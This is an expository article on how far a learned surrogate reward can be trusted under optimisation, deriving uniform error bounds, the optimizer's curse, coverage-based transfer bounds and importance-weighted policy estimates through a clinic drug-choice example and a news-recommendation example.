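# How far a learned surrogate reward can be trusted when it is optimised: uniform error bounds, sample size and class size

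## True reward, surrogate reward and the guarantee for one fixed policy

Many procedures in statistics and machine learning have to choose among options whose true values they cannot observe. They estimate each option's value from past data and select the option with the highest estimate. Because the estimates contain errors, the selected option tends to be one whose value is overestimated. A uniform error bound limits this error. With high probability, all the estimates are simultaneously within a known distance of the true values, so the bound also holds for the selected option. Its width depends on the amount of data and on the number or variety of options it covers.

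Suppose a clinic treats one illness with either of two drugs. It has 10,000 old records, each listing what the doctor knew about the patient (age, blood pressure, earlier illnesses), which drug the patient received, and how well the patient was three months later on a scale from 0 to 1. The clinic wants to replace its doctors' case-by-case judgement with the written rule under which future patients will do best.

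A rule of this kind is a *policy*, written π. It chooses an action (a drug) in each situation (a patient), possibly with some randomness. The *true reward* r(x, a) is the health that a patient with characteristics x would reach on average with drug a, and J(π) is the average true reward over the clinic's patients when π chooses the drugs. J(π) is unknown, but the clinic can use its records to compute a *surrogate reward*, which is an estimate of the true reward. It is written r̂(x, a) for a single patient and drug and Ĵ(π) for a whole policy. The surrogate might be a formula that predicts the outcome for any patient on either drug, or something cruder, such as the average outcome among patients who received the drug that π would have chosen for them. This average is misleading if the doctors kept one drug for the sicker patients.

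The doctors' old habits are also a policy, the *reference policy* π₀, which determines which combinations of patient and drug the records contain. The data are *offline*, meaning that the clinic takes no new measurements while it searches for a rule. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives electronic health records as a standard case, since trying out treatments to learn from them can be costly and risky.

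The measure of success is *regret*, J(π⋆) − J(π̂), where π̂ is the policy the clinic ends up with and π⋆ is a policy to compare it with. Usually π⋆ is the best member of a class Π of policies the clinic is willing to consider, for instance rules short enough to print on a card. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017) traces the study of treatment rules in terms of regret in econometrics to Manski's 2004 work. Because π̂ depends on which patients were in the records, its regret is random. As *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018) explains, the usual guarantee therefore holds only with high probability, meaning that it may fail for a fraction δ of the datasets the clinic could have had.

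### One policy, chosen before anyone opens the records

Suppose the clinic had one particular rule in mind from the start, and suppose for simplicity that all 10,000 patients received their drugs according to it. Then Ĵ(π) is just the average of n independent outcomes between 0 and 1. The tool for this case is an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. In the form that Weisstein, in *Hoeffding Inequality*, gives, it concerns the sum S of n independent random variables, the i-th of which always lies between aᵢ and bᵢ:

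P(|S − E[S]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

Here every interval has length 1, so the sum in the denominator is n. Dividing S by n turns it into an average, and writing t = nε gives

P(|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the error width:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69, so the width is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.014. If the average outcome in the records is 0.62, the clinic can report a true reward between 0.606 and 0.634, using a method that is wrong for at most one dataset in twenty. The inequality requires only that the outcomes be independent and lie between 0 and 1.

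Halving the interval's width takes four times as many records, but the width is much less sensitive to δ. Cutting δ a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005, only widens the interval from 0.014 to 0.020.

### Why the guarantee fails for a policy chosen by its score

The calculation above can fail badly if the clinic searches the records for a rule with a high score. Suppose, as an extreme case, that neither drug has any effect and each patient's outcome is 1 or 0 with equal probability. The clinic builds a rule from the records. For each patient who recovered, the rule prescribes the recorded drug to anyone with exactly the same particulars. For each patient who did not, it prescribes the other drug. The particulars include date of birth and blood pressure, so hardly any two patients share them all, and the entries do not conflict. The surrogate reward is the average outcome of the patients whose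 recorded drug agrees with the rule. There are about 5,000 of them and all recovered, so the surrogate reward is 1. The true reward is 0.5, as it is for every rule. The error is therefore 0.5, while Hoeffding's inequality with n = 5,000 gives a bound of 0.019.

No clinic would propose such a rule, but a search through a rich enough class will find it or one close to it, because no rule scores higher.

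Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each fixed policy, so the datasets on which that policy's score is off by more than ε have total probability at most δ. But these datasets differ from policy to policy, and whoever picks the top scorer is in effect searching for a policy whose score on the observed dataset is too high by more than ε. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) makes the same point about averages in general. The average of a fixed function over a sample is strongly concentrated around its expectation, but this stops being true once the function may depend on the sample. The paper gives the example of Kaggle's data-analysis competitions, where entrants repeatedly tune their models against the same test set. Comparing their scores with those on a fresh test set frequently reveals significant overfitting.

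Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that even when every estimate is unbiased (right on average), the option with the highest estimate should be expected to turn out worse than estimated.

It helps to see where in the regret the trouble sits. Adding and subtracting the surrogate scores gives

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = [J(π⋆) − Ĵ(π⋆)] + [Ĵ(π⋆) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest surrogate reward in the class. The argument for one fixed policy is enough for the bracket containing only π⋆, because π⋆ does not depend on the records. All the difficulty is in the bracket containing only π̂. Jin and colleagues, who prove a version of this decomposition for multi-step decisions, call the contribution of π̂ "spurious correlation", because the policy and the errors in its score both come from the same data.

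One remedy is to choose the rule using half of the records and score it on the other half. The rule is fixed before it is scored on the second half, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again. This gives an unbiased score for the chosen rule, but the clinic still can't tell how much better the best rule would have been, and it can use the second half only once. Dwork and colleagues note that if each of m successive choices uses fresh data, the data available for each shrinks by a factor of m on average.

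A uniform bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, |Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε for every π in Π. It differs from the earlier guarantee only in that "for every π" is now inside the probability, so a single dataset must give accurate estimates for all the policies at once. When it does, the outer two brackets are at most ε each and the regret is at most 2ε, however the search was carried out. *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) describes this as its strategy for bounding regret, and Dwork and colleagues count it as the classical approach in theoretical machine learning. For a finite class, the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of the individual policies, is enough to obtain a uniform bound.

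A uniform bound must depend on the size of the class Π. If Π contains every possible rule, it contains the memorising rule, whose error is 0.5, so no uniform bound for that class can be narrower than 0.5 on these data.

### Where the data are thin

So far the error has come from chance, and the question has been how selection affects it. Error also arises when the surrogate is used on actions that the reference policy rarely took, and the two sources often occur together. Jin and colleagues consider a choice among several actions whose observed rewards carry random noise with standard deviation 1. Suppose, for example, that there are ten actions, all with true reward zero, and that nine have 10,000 records each while the tenth has only one. The averages of the nine have standard deviation 0.01, and that of the tenth has standard deviation 1. The tenth action then has the highest average about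 half the time, and when it does, its estimate is too high by about 0.8 on average.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, distinguish overoptimisation, in which the surrogate reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, from ordinary overfitting. They describe overoptimisation as a causal or counterfactual problem, because the decision maker cannot directly evaluate the effect of its actions when the data do not cover all the alternatives.

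The *coverage coefficient* measures how far a policy strays from what the data contain. It is the average, when π chooses the actions, of the ratio between the probability that π gives to the action and the probability that π₀ gives to it:

C(π) = E_π[ π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ].

When π = π₀, the ratio is always 1, so C is 1. C is larger for any other policy, and it equals 1/p for a policy that always takes an action to which π₀ gives probability p. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also write C as one plus twice the chi-squared divergence of π from π₀, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

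What makes this particular average useful is that it converts accuracy on the old data into accuracy elsewhere. Write Δ = |r̂(x, a) − r(x, a)| for the size of the surrogate's error on one patient and drug, and MSE₀ = E_π₀[Δ²] for its mean squared error when the reference policy chooses the drugs. Let w = π(a|x)/π₀(a|x). Averaging Δ under π is the same as averaging wΔ under π₀, because the weight w exactly replaces one set of probabilities by the other:

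E_π[Δ] = E_π₀[wΔ].

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares, so

E_π₀[wΔ] ≤ √E_π₀[w²] · √E_π₀[Δ²].

In E_π₀[w²], one of the two factors w turns the average under π₀ back into an average under π, which leaves E_π[w] = C(π). Hence

E_π[ |r̂ − r| ] ≤ √( C(π) · MSE₀ ).

If Ĵ(π) is the average of r̂ under π, the same quantity bounds |Ĵ(π) − J(π)|. This bound is useful only if π₀ gives some probability to everything π might do, because otherwise C(π) is infinite.

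Suppose the clinic's doctors gave the old drug to 99% of patients and the new drug to 1%, regardless of the patient. The clinic fits a prediction formula to the records, and the formula is off by 0.01 for the old drug and 0.3 for the new one. The larger error has little effect on the fit because only about 100 records in 10,000 involve the new drug. The mean squared error under the reference policy is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.09, or about 0.001.

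| Policy | C(π) | Mean absolute error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| Always the old drug | 1.01 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| Either drug by coin toss | 25.3 | 0.155 | 0.159 |
| Always the new drug | 100 | 0.300 | 0.316 |

The bound is loose for policies close to the doctors' habits and nearly exact for those far from them. There is also a limit to how much a better method could help. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how to choose among language-model responses using an imperfect surrogate. They prove that for any selection method, and any coverage level C of at least 16 that the reference policy allows, there is a case where the comparison policy's coverage coefficient is at most C but the method's regret is at least a quarter of √(C · MSE₀).

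Once the surrogate is fixed, nothing in the Cauchy-Schwarz argument is random, so the bound holds for every policy simultaneously, including one that an optimiser picked for its high score. Randomness in the records affects the bound only through MSE₀, which more records can reduce. C(π) depends only on the two policies, so more records from the same doctors with the same habits do not change it. To give "always the new drug" the same bound as the reference policy, the clinic would need a mean squared error a hundred times smaller. For plain averages, whose squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, that requires a hundred times as many records.

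### When the records measure the wrong thing

Some errors do not shrink as n grows. Let q(x, a) be the average of the values recorded for (x, a). Then |r̂ − r| ≤ |r̂ − q| + |q − r|, and more data reduce only the first term.

Obermeyer and colleagues found a case of this in hospital software, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* recounts. To identify high-risk patients for extra care, the software used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients had cost less because they had had poorer access to care, so the software underestimated how ill they were. The finding concerns a single algorithm at one academic medical centre. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that a better target could have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving additional support there from 17.7% to 46.5%.

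The transfer inequality still holds in this case, because MSE₀ measures the distance to the true reward whatever the cause of the error. But nobody can estimate MSE₀ from the records any more. A fresh set of 10,000 records would also contain costs, so a surrogate that predicted costs perfectly would pass the test.

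## Choosing the best-scoring option from a finite list

Forecasting is a simple setting for working out a uniform bound because a forecast does not affect what happens to the patient. Suppose the clinic wants to predict, at a patient's first visit, whether the illness will return within a year. It has a list of candidate rules, each of which uses a patient's details to predict yes or no, and 10,000 records of patients whose later history it knows. It can test every rule on all 10,000 records, and the records show the outcome it wants to predict, so a rule's score differs from its true accuracy only by chance.

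In the notation for policies, the action is the forecast, and the reward is 1 if the forecast is right and 0 if wrong. J(π) is the share of future patients for whom π is right, and Ĵ(π) is the share of the n records on which π is right. Π is the list of rules, which the clinic drew up before looking at the records, and π̂ is the rule with the highest score.

### The derivation

For each rule on the list, taken by itself, Hoeffding's inequality gives

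P(|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Call a score bad if it is off by ε or more. By the union bound, the probability that the list contains at least one bad score is at most the sum of the |Π| separate probabilities:

P(|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≥ ε for some π in Π) ≤ 2|Π| exp(−2nε²).

The scores need not be independent of one another for this step. That matters here, because all of them come from the same 10,000 patients. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and taking logarithms gives 2nε² = ln(2|Π|/δ), and therefore

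ε = √( ln(2|Π|/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the list contains no bad score. Whenever that is so,

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − ε ≥ Ĵ(π⋆) − ε ≥ J(π⋆) − 2ε,

where π⋆ is the best rule on the list. The outer two inequalities hold because the scores of π̂ and π⋆ are accurate to within ε, and the middle one because π̂ has the highest score. So the chosen rule is within two widths of the best. If the clinic's search is imperfect and stops at a rule whose score is γ below the top, the same steps give 2ε + γ.

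To guarantee a regret of at most η, the clinic sets 2ε = η and solves for the number of records:

n = 2 ln(2|Π|/δ) / η².

With δ = 0.05 the numbers are as follows.

| Rules on the list | Width at n = 10,000 | Regret at most | Records needed for regret 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.046 | 53,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.030 | 0.059 | 87,500 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.035 | 0.070 | 122,000 |

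Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, narrows the width slightly by counting only the errors that can lead the clinic to choose a worse rule. Either some rule scores too high or the best rule scores too low. These are |Π| + 1 one-sided events, so |Π| + 1 replaces 2|Π| in the formula. For a thousand rules, the width drops from 0.0230 to 0.0223.

### Why the length of the list matters so little

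Going from a thousand rules to a million adds less than 0.007 to the width ε, because large errors in an average are rare. At a width of 0.014, a single rule has a 5% chance of a bad score, meaning one that is off by more than the width. At a width of 0.023 the chance is one in 20,000, so a thousand rules together have at most a 5% chance of a bad score. The chance for each rule falls exponentially in ε², so the width only has to grow with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length.

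At a permitted regret of 0.02, the clinic needs about 34,500 more records if the list becomes a thousand times longer, whether it grows from a thousand rules to a million or from a million to a billion. Greater accuracy requires far more records. Halving the permitted regret to 0.01 quadruples the requirement, from 53,000 to 212,000 records for a thousand rules, because the standard deviation of an average shrinks only as 1/√n, regardless of the list's length.

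The formula also gives the maximum length of the clinic's list. With a width of ε, n records are enough for up to (δ/2) exp(2nε²) rules, which is more than 10⁸⁵ when n is 10,000 and ε is 0.1.

Even so, some easily described classes are too large. Yes-or-no answers for 10,000 patients can be given in 2^10,000 ways. Suppose the clinic knows the patients' particulars but not yet who relapsed, and lists one rule for each way of answering. Then ln |Π| is 6,931 and the width is 0.59, which gives very little information about a share that must lie between 0 and 1. The width could not be much smaller, because the list contains a memorising rule like the one in the drug example, and that rule's score is off by 0.5 if relapses are as random as fair coin tosses.

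### Searching harder and searching wider

The bound covers every rule on the list, so it holds however the clinic chooses one. The clinic may try ten rules at random, compute all million scores and take the highest, or deliberately look for the rule whose score most overstates its true value.

Suppose the clinic first draws 1,000 rules from the million without regard to the records, and tries only those. The width for these is 0.023. If it then searches the whole million, the error in the winning score may well grow, but with 95% probability it stays below 0.030, because the bound for the million covers the worst choice that any search of that list could make.

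A similar limit applies to overoptimisation. If all the scores are accurate to within ε and the search moves from a rule π₁ to a rule π₂ with a higher score, then J(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₂) − ε ≥ Ĵ(π₁) − ε ≥ J(π₁) − 2ε. Further search within the list can lower the true reward while it raises the surrogate, but the total loss from any starting point is at most 2ε.

The guarantee weakens when the search makes the list longer, which is easy to miss. Suppose a statistician scores twenty rules, studies the patients for whom the best one failed, and writes a twenty-first rule to fix those failures. She has scored 21 rules, but |Π| in the formula must be larger than 21, because different records would have shown her different failures and led her to write a different rule. The list has to contain every rule she might have written, given any records the clinic could have had.

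A longer list may contain a better rule, but with 10,000 records, going from a thousand rules to a million raises 2ε by 0.013. Judged by the guarantee alone, the longer list is worth using if its best rule is right for at least 1.3 percentage points more patients than the best of the thousand.

### The optimizer's curse

The uniform bound limits the error in the winning score with high probability. Smith and Winkler studied the average error, which they call the expected disappointment. In their simplest simulation every option has a true value of zero, and the estimates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook passage that gives a figure of about 2 for 30 options.

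Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the expected disappointment is never negative. In the present notation it reads

Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − J(π⋆) ≥ Ĵ(π⋆) − J(π⋆).

The first step holds because π⋆ has the highest true reward, and the second because π̂ has the highest score. Each score equals the true reward on average, so the last expression has mean zero.

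An upper limit takes a few more lines. Let Z be the largest of |Π| errors, each of them normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. For any positive number λ,

exp(λE[Z]) ≤ E[exp(λZ)] ≤ |Π| exp(λ²σ²/2).

The first inequality is Jensen's, which applies because the exponential function is convex. The second replaces the largest of the terms exp(λ × error) by the sum of them all, each of which averages exp(λ²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[Z] ≤ ln|Π|/λ + λσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln|Π|)/σ, and there it equals

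σ √(2 ln|Π|).

The bound is 2.15σ for ten options, well above the simulated 1.54σ. For a thousand options it is 3.7σ, against a true average of about 3.2σ, and for a million it is 5.3σ, against 4.9σ. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, note that the bound approaches equality as the number of independent errors grows.

A share computed from n records has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). Substituting this for σ turns σ√(2 ln|Π|) into √(ln|Π|/(2n)), which is the uniform width without the part that depends on δ. With 10,000 records and a thousand equally good rules whose errors are independent, the winner's score would be too high by about 0.016 on average. The uniform width is 0.023, so the bound could be only slightly tighter in such a case.

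Disappointment is different from regret. When all the options are equally good, disappointment is at its largest but regret is zero, because any choice is as good as any other. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the original figures for this case, which Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce. At Δ = 1 the corrected expected disappointment is 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The corrected figures are 0.21 and 92% at Δ = 2, and 0.07 and 98% at Δ = 3. A wrong choice at Δ = 1 loses at least 1 in true value, so the average regret is at least 0.27, even though disappointment is lower than at Δ = 0.

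### The Bayesian correction and what it requires

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the scores as noisy evidence. In the words that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes from them, the decision maker starts by assigning "a prior distribution on the vector of true values", which describes what she would expect before seeing any score. She adds a model of how accurate the scores are, uses Bayes' rule to compute the average true reward of each option given all the scores, and chooses the option for which this posterior mean is highest. If the true rewards vary normally around m with standard deviation τ, and the scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the posterior mean is

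m + (Ĵ(π) − m) · τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Suppose the clinic expects forecasting rules of this kind to be right for about 70% of patients, give or take 0.5 percentage points, and the errors in the scores have the same spread. If the top-scoring rule scores 72%, the clinic should then expect it to be right for 71% of patients.

The corrected estimates are free of the curse if the prior and the error model are right. The original scores are correct on average for given true rewards, but the decision maker knows the scores and not the true rewards. The posterior mean is correct on average for given scores, and her choice depends only on the scores, so choosing the option with the highest posterior mean introduces no bias.

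When all the scores are equally accurate and every option has the same prior, the correction lowers the forecast for the winner but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change if some scores are noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. Each label shows the true number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls. The dice for one box have a single side, so its label of 50 is exact, while the dice for the other nine have 20 sides. The highest label among the nine is 60, but each of these boxes holds 45 coins.

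Whether the correction helps here depends on the prior. Suppose the decision maker expects about 45 coins in a box, with a standard deviation of 5. The difference between two 20-sided dice has a standard deviation of about 8, so the formula lowers the estimate for the box labelled 60 to roughly 49, and she correctly takes the box marked 50. If her prior has a standard deviation of 10, the estimate is 54 and she takes the wrong box.

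Ben-Haim accepts that the Bayesian choice removes the optimizer's curse, but asks where the decision maker would get the distributions it requires. One answer is Smith and Winkler's hierarchical analysis, which uses the spread of the scores to help determine the prior. This still requires assuming that the options are similar enough to learn about one from the rest.

To compute the uniform bound, the clinic needs only the number of independent records, the range of the outcomes and the length of the list. The bound holds whatever the true rewards are, even if a reasonable prior would have treated them as nearly impossible, but it limits the error without giving a best guess of the true reward. If the winning rule from a list of a thousand scores 0.72, the clinic can conclude that its true reward is at least 0.697, but the bound gives no reason to prefer 0.71 to any other value the bound allows.

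Ben-Haim's rule also needs no prior, but the decision maker must supply the reward q that she needs and an error scale s for each option. She prefers the option with the largest value of (Ĵ(π) − q)/s, where Ĵ(π) is the option's score. This value is how far the score can overestimate the reward, in units of s, before the reward falls below q. The choice can depend on q. If she needs 0.58, an option that scores 0.60 with s = 0.005 beats one that scores 0.62 with s = 0.02, because the values are 4 and 2. If she needs 0.61, she prefers the second option, because only its value is positive.

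### When the union bound is loose

If the clinic lists every rule twice, |Π| doubles and the bound widens slightly, but the errors don't change. Adding near-copies of the rules has almost the same effect. Two rules that differ only in setting an age limit at 61 or 62 agree on most patients, so their scores are too high or too low together, and the union bound does not account for this.

Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of correlation with two equally good options. Each option's score is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the winning score is too high by half that amount on average. If the two errors are always the same, the winning score's average error is zero.

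The bound becomes extremely loose for large models. Any model that a computer can store belongs to a finite class, because it consists of a finite number of bits. Sutherland considers an image classifier of 100 megabytes, or 800 million bits, for which the natural logarithm of the class size is about 555 million. To guarantee, with probability one half, that the trained classifier's error rate is within 20 percentage points of the best in the class, the formula requires about 28 billion examples. Changing one parameter by 0.00001 produces another member of the class, and the union bound counts its error as an entirely separate risk. One remedy is to use a single representative for each group of near-copies and add a small allowance for the differences, which also works for infinite classes.

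Another kind of waste comes from options that are plainly inferior. A rule that is right for half the patients has practically no chance of winning against rules that are right for 70%, but it counts in |Π| like any other. Russo and Zou replace ln|Π| by a quantity that depends on how the choice actually comes about. Imagine that the clinic could draw its records afresh many times, and let p(π) be the probability that π wins. The *entropy* of the choice is

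H(π̂) = Σ p(π) ln(1/p(π)).

It equals ln|Π| if every rule is equally likely to win, and zero if the same rule always wins. The *mutual information* I between the choice and the scores measures how much knowing one would reveal about the other. It is never larger than the entropy, and it equals the entropy when the scores alone determine the choice. For averages of n outcomes between 0 and 1, Russo and Zou's result is

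| E[Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)] | ≤ √( I / (2n) ).

It follows from an inequality that bounds how far a given amount of information can shift an average. The same inequality applies to an optimiser with a KL budget.

With 10,000 records and a thousand rules equally likely to win, the bound is 0.019. If 990 of the rules never win and the other ten win equally often, I is ln 10 and the bound is 0.011. If one rule wins 99% of the time and the rest share the remaining 1%, I is about 0.125 and the bound is 0.0025. Russo and Zou simulated a thousand options, one of which had a higher true value than the others. As they raised that value, both the entropy of the choice and the bias fell.

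The result also covers choices that use the data without using the scores. Suppose a researcher measures many biological markers, picks the one that varies most between patients, and reports its average. If the measurements are normally distributed, the sample average and sample variance are independent, so the information is zero and the reported average has no bias. Choosing partly at random also reduces the information. If the clinic picks at random among the ten highest-scoring of a thousand equally good rules with independent errors, I falls from ln 1,000 to ln 100.

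The clinic knows |Π| before it opens the records, but it can only estimate I, which depends on the unknown true rewards. The bound also covers only the average error over all the datasets the clinic might have had, so it gives no 95% guarantee for the dataset at hand. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) uses the same mutual information to derive a stronger correction for significance tests than Russo and Zou's result implies. Near-copies remain a problem. If two good rules differ on only a few patients, chance decides which scores higher, so the choice between them carries close to ln 2 of information, even though picking the worse one does almost no harm.

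### Using the same records again

An analyst who lets each answer from the records shape her next question can enlarge the class very quickly. Dwork and colleagues give an example with n records of d measurements each, all of them pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The analyst looks for a weighted sum of the measurements with a high average, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. She checks the average of each measurement separately and gives it the weight 1/√d if the average is positive and −1/√d if it is negative. The true average of any such sum is zero. But each of the d averages has an expected absolute value of √(2/(πn)) (here π is the number 3.14), and her weighted sum adds up d of these and divides by √d. Its expected score is therefore

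√( 2d / (πn) ).

With 10,000 records and 10,000 measurements, this is 0.80. If she had picked the measurement with the highest average, the expected score would have been at most √(2 ln 10,000 / 10,000), or 0.043.

Both analyses begin with the same 10,000 averages. In the simple one, the choice is among 10,000 options, and in the other it is among 2^10,000 patterns of signs. With |Π| = 2^10,000 and σ = 1/√n, the bound σ√(2 ln|Π|) is 1.18, so a score of 0.80 is unsurprising.

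According to Dwork and colleagues, on the order of ln(m)/τ² records are enough to answer m questions to within τ if the analyst fixes the questions in advance. If each question may depend on earlier answers, and the answers are plain averages, the number of records has to grow in proportion to m. But choosing questions adaptively makes no difference if they all come from a class that the records already cover uniformly.

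The accuracy of the final score depends on how much the earlier answers reveal about the data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, observe that if those answers add up to k bits, at most 2^k histories could have led to the final question, and the union bound can cover them all. Suppose the clinic sets aside 10,000 new records and lets a statistician ask ten yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a certain rule is right for at least 70% of these patients. There are 1,024 possible sequences of answers. If she learns nothing else from those records, the score on them of the rule she finally proposes is accurate to within about 0.023, as if she had picked the rule from a list of about a thousand. Answers given to six decimal places would reveal far more than yes-or-no answers.

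The same paper reports an experiment on what happens without such limits. The simulated data had 10,000 attributes, none of them related to the labels, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. The analyst had 10,000 records for training and another 10,000 held out for checking. She kept only attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its measured accuracy was the same on both sets, at more than 63%. The held-out records no longer provided an independent test because she had used them to check every attribute when building the classifier.

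The proposed remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the held-out records. When she submits a function, the algorithm compares its average on the training records with its average on the held-out ones. If the two are close, it returns only the training average, so she learns almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out average with random noise added and uses up part of a fixed budget. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and when 20 of the attributes did carry a signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. The experiment used less noise than the proof requires.

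The guarantee rests on differential privacy, which was first developed to protect individuals in a database. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the probabilities of its outputs. Dwork and colleagues had shown earlier that a differentially private analysis cannot overfit by much, and that adding noise to each answer reduces the number of records needed for m adaptive questions from order m to roughly √m. *More General Queries and Less Generalization Error in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) improves the accuracy bounds and extends them to more kinds of question. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n² adaptive questions from n records.

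The guarantee for a single option applies to the winner if the clinic scores it on records that were not used to choose it. If the clinic chooses on one half of its 10,000 records and scores the winner on the other, the width is 0.019, however long the list was. The uniform bound on all 10,000 records gives 0.030 for a list of a million rules. Splitting the records in half gives the narrower interval for the winner when the list has more than 2/δ rules, which is 40 here.

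Splitting the data leaves the clinic only half of it for choosing, which raises the regret bound from 0.059 to 0.084 for a list of a million options. Cross-fitting recovers some of this loss by choosing on each half, scoring each choice on the other half, and averaging the two scores. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares ways of estimating the value of the treatment that did best in a trial, finds that cross-fitting performs best when the treatments are similar. When the differences are moderate, methods that repeatedly resample the data often have a low mean squared error.

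## Learning a decision rule from logged choices

In the forecasting example, every record showed whether each rule on the list would have been right. The records of a system that acts on people contain much less information. If a news site shows each visitor one article, its records show whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether they would have clicked on any of the others. Machine-learning researchers call this *bandit feedback*, after the slot machines ("one-armed bandits") where a player sees only the payout of the arm she pulls.

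Suppose the site chose its articles partly at random and logged four things at each visit: the situation x (the information available about the visitor), the action a (the article), the probability p = π₀(a|x) of choosing that article, and the reward r, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The task is to use 100,000 such records to find which of a million candidate rules would earn the most clicks.

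### Weighting the records

As in the clinic, the average reward among visits where the site happened to do what a rule prescribes can mislead. If the site mostly showed the sports article to keen readers, that article looks better than it is. The logged probabilities make it possible to correct for this. The *importance-weighted estimate* multiplies each reward by the ratio between the new policy's probability for the logged action and the old one's:

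Ĵ(π) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ · π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / pᵢ.

For a deterministic rule, the ratio is 1/pᵢ if the rule agrees with the logged action and 0 if it doesn't. If the rule picks an article that the site showed with probability 0.05, a click on that article counts 20 times, because the site showed it to one in twenty such visitors on average.

The estimate is unbiased because the weights turn an average under π₀ into an average under π, as they did in the derivation of the coverage bound. For a single visitor x,

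Σₐ π₀(a|x) · [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] · r(x, a) = Σₐ π(a|x) · r(x, a).

Averaging over visitors gives J(π). This holds however rewards depend on visitors or articles, provided π₀ gives some probability to every action that π might take. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) points out that if the old system was deterministic or never tried some actions, it is easy to construct cases where no amount of data leads to the best policy.

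### How rare actions widen the bound

Suppose every probability π₀(a|x) is at least 0.05. Each term of the average then lies between 0 and 20, where in the forecasting example it lay between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound over the million rules work as before, except that the width is multiplied by 20. With δ = 0.05,

ε = 20 · √( ln(2 × 1,000,000 / 0.05) / (2 × 100,000) ) = 20 · √( 17.50 / 200,000 ) ≈ 0.19.

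This is too pessimistic about the weights. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the terms, so it has to allow for the largest variance that a quantity between 0 and 20 can have, which is 100. But a term of 20 comes from an action that the site takes on one visit in twenty, so such terms are rare. With w for the weight, the variance of a term is at most

E_π₀[w²r²] ≤ E_π₀[w²] = C(π) ≤ 20,

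where C(π) is the coverage coefficient.

*Bernstein's inequality* takes the variance into account. Let Y be a term minus its mean, with |Y| ≤ B and variance at most v. Expanding the exponential function as a series, and using E|Y|ᵏ ≤ vBᵏ⁻² and k! ≥ 2 · 3ᵏ⁻², gives for any λ between 0 and 3/B

E[exp(λY)] ≤ exp( λ²v / (2(1 − λB/3)) ).

By Markov's inequality, the probability that the average of n such terms is ε or more is at most exp(−λnε) times the n-th power of this. Choosing λ = ε/(v + Bε/3) and treating errors in the other direction the same way leads to

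P(|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp( −nε² / (2v + 2Bε/3) ).

Multiplying by |Π|, setting the result equal to δ and writing L = ln(2|Π|/δ) gives a quadratic equation for ε, whose solution is

ε = BL/(3n) + √( (BL/(3n))² + 2vL/n ).

With L = 17.50 and v = B = 20, the first term is 0.0012 and the square root is 0.0837, so the width is about 0.085. The advantage over Hoeffding's inequality grows as the rarest action becomes rarer.

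| Smallest probability | Largest weight | Width by Hoeffding | Width by Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.047 | 0.042 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.19 | 0.085 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.19 |
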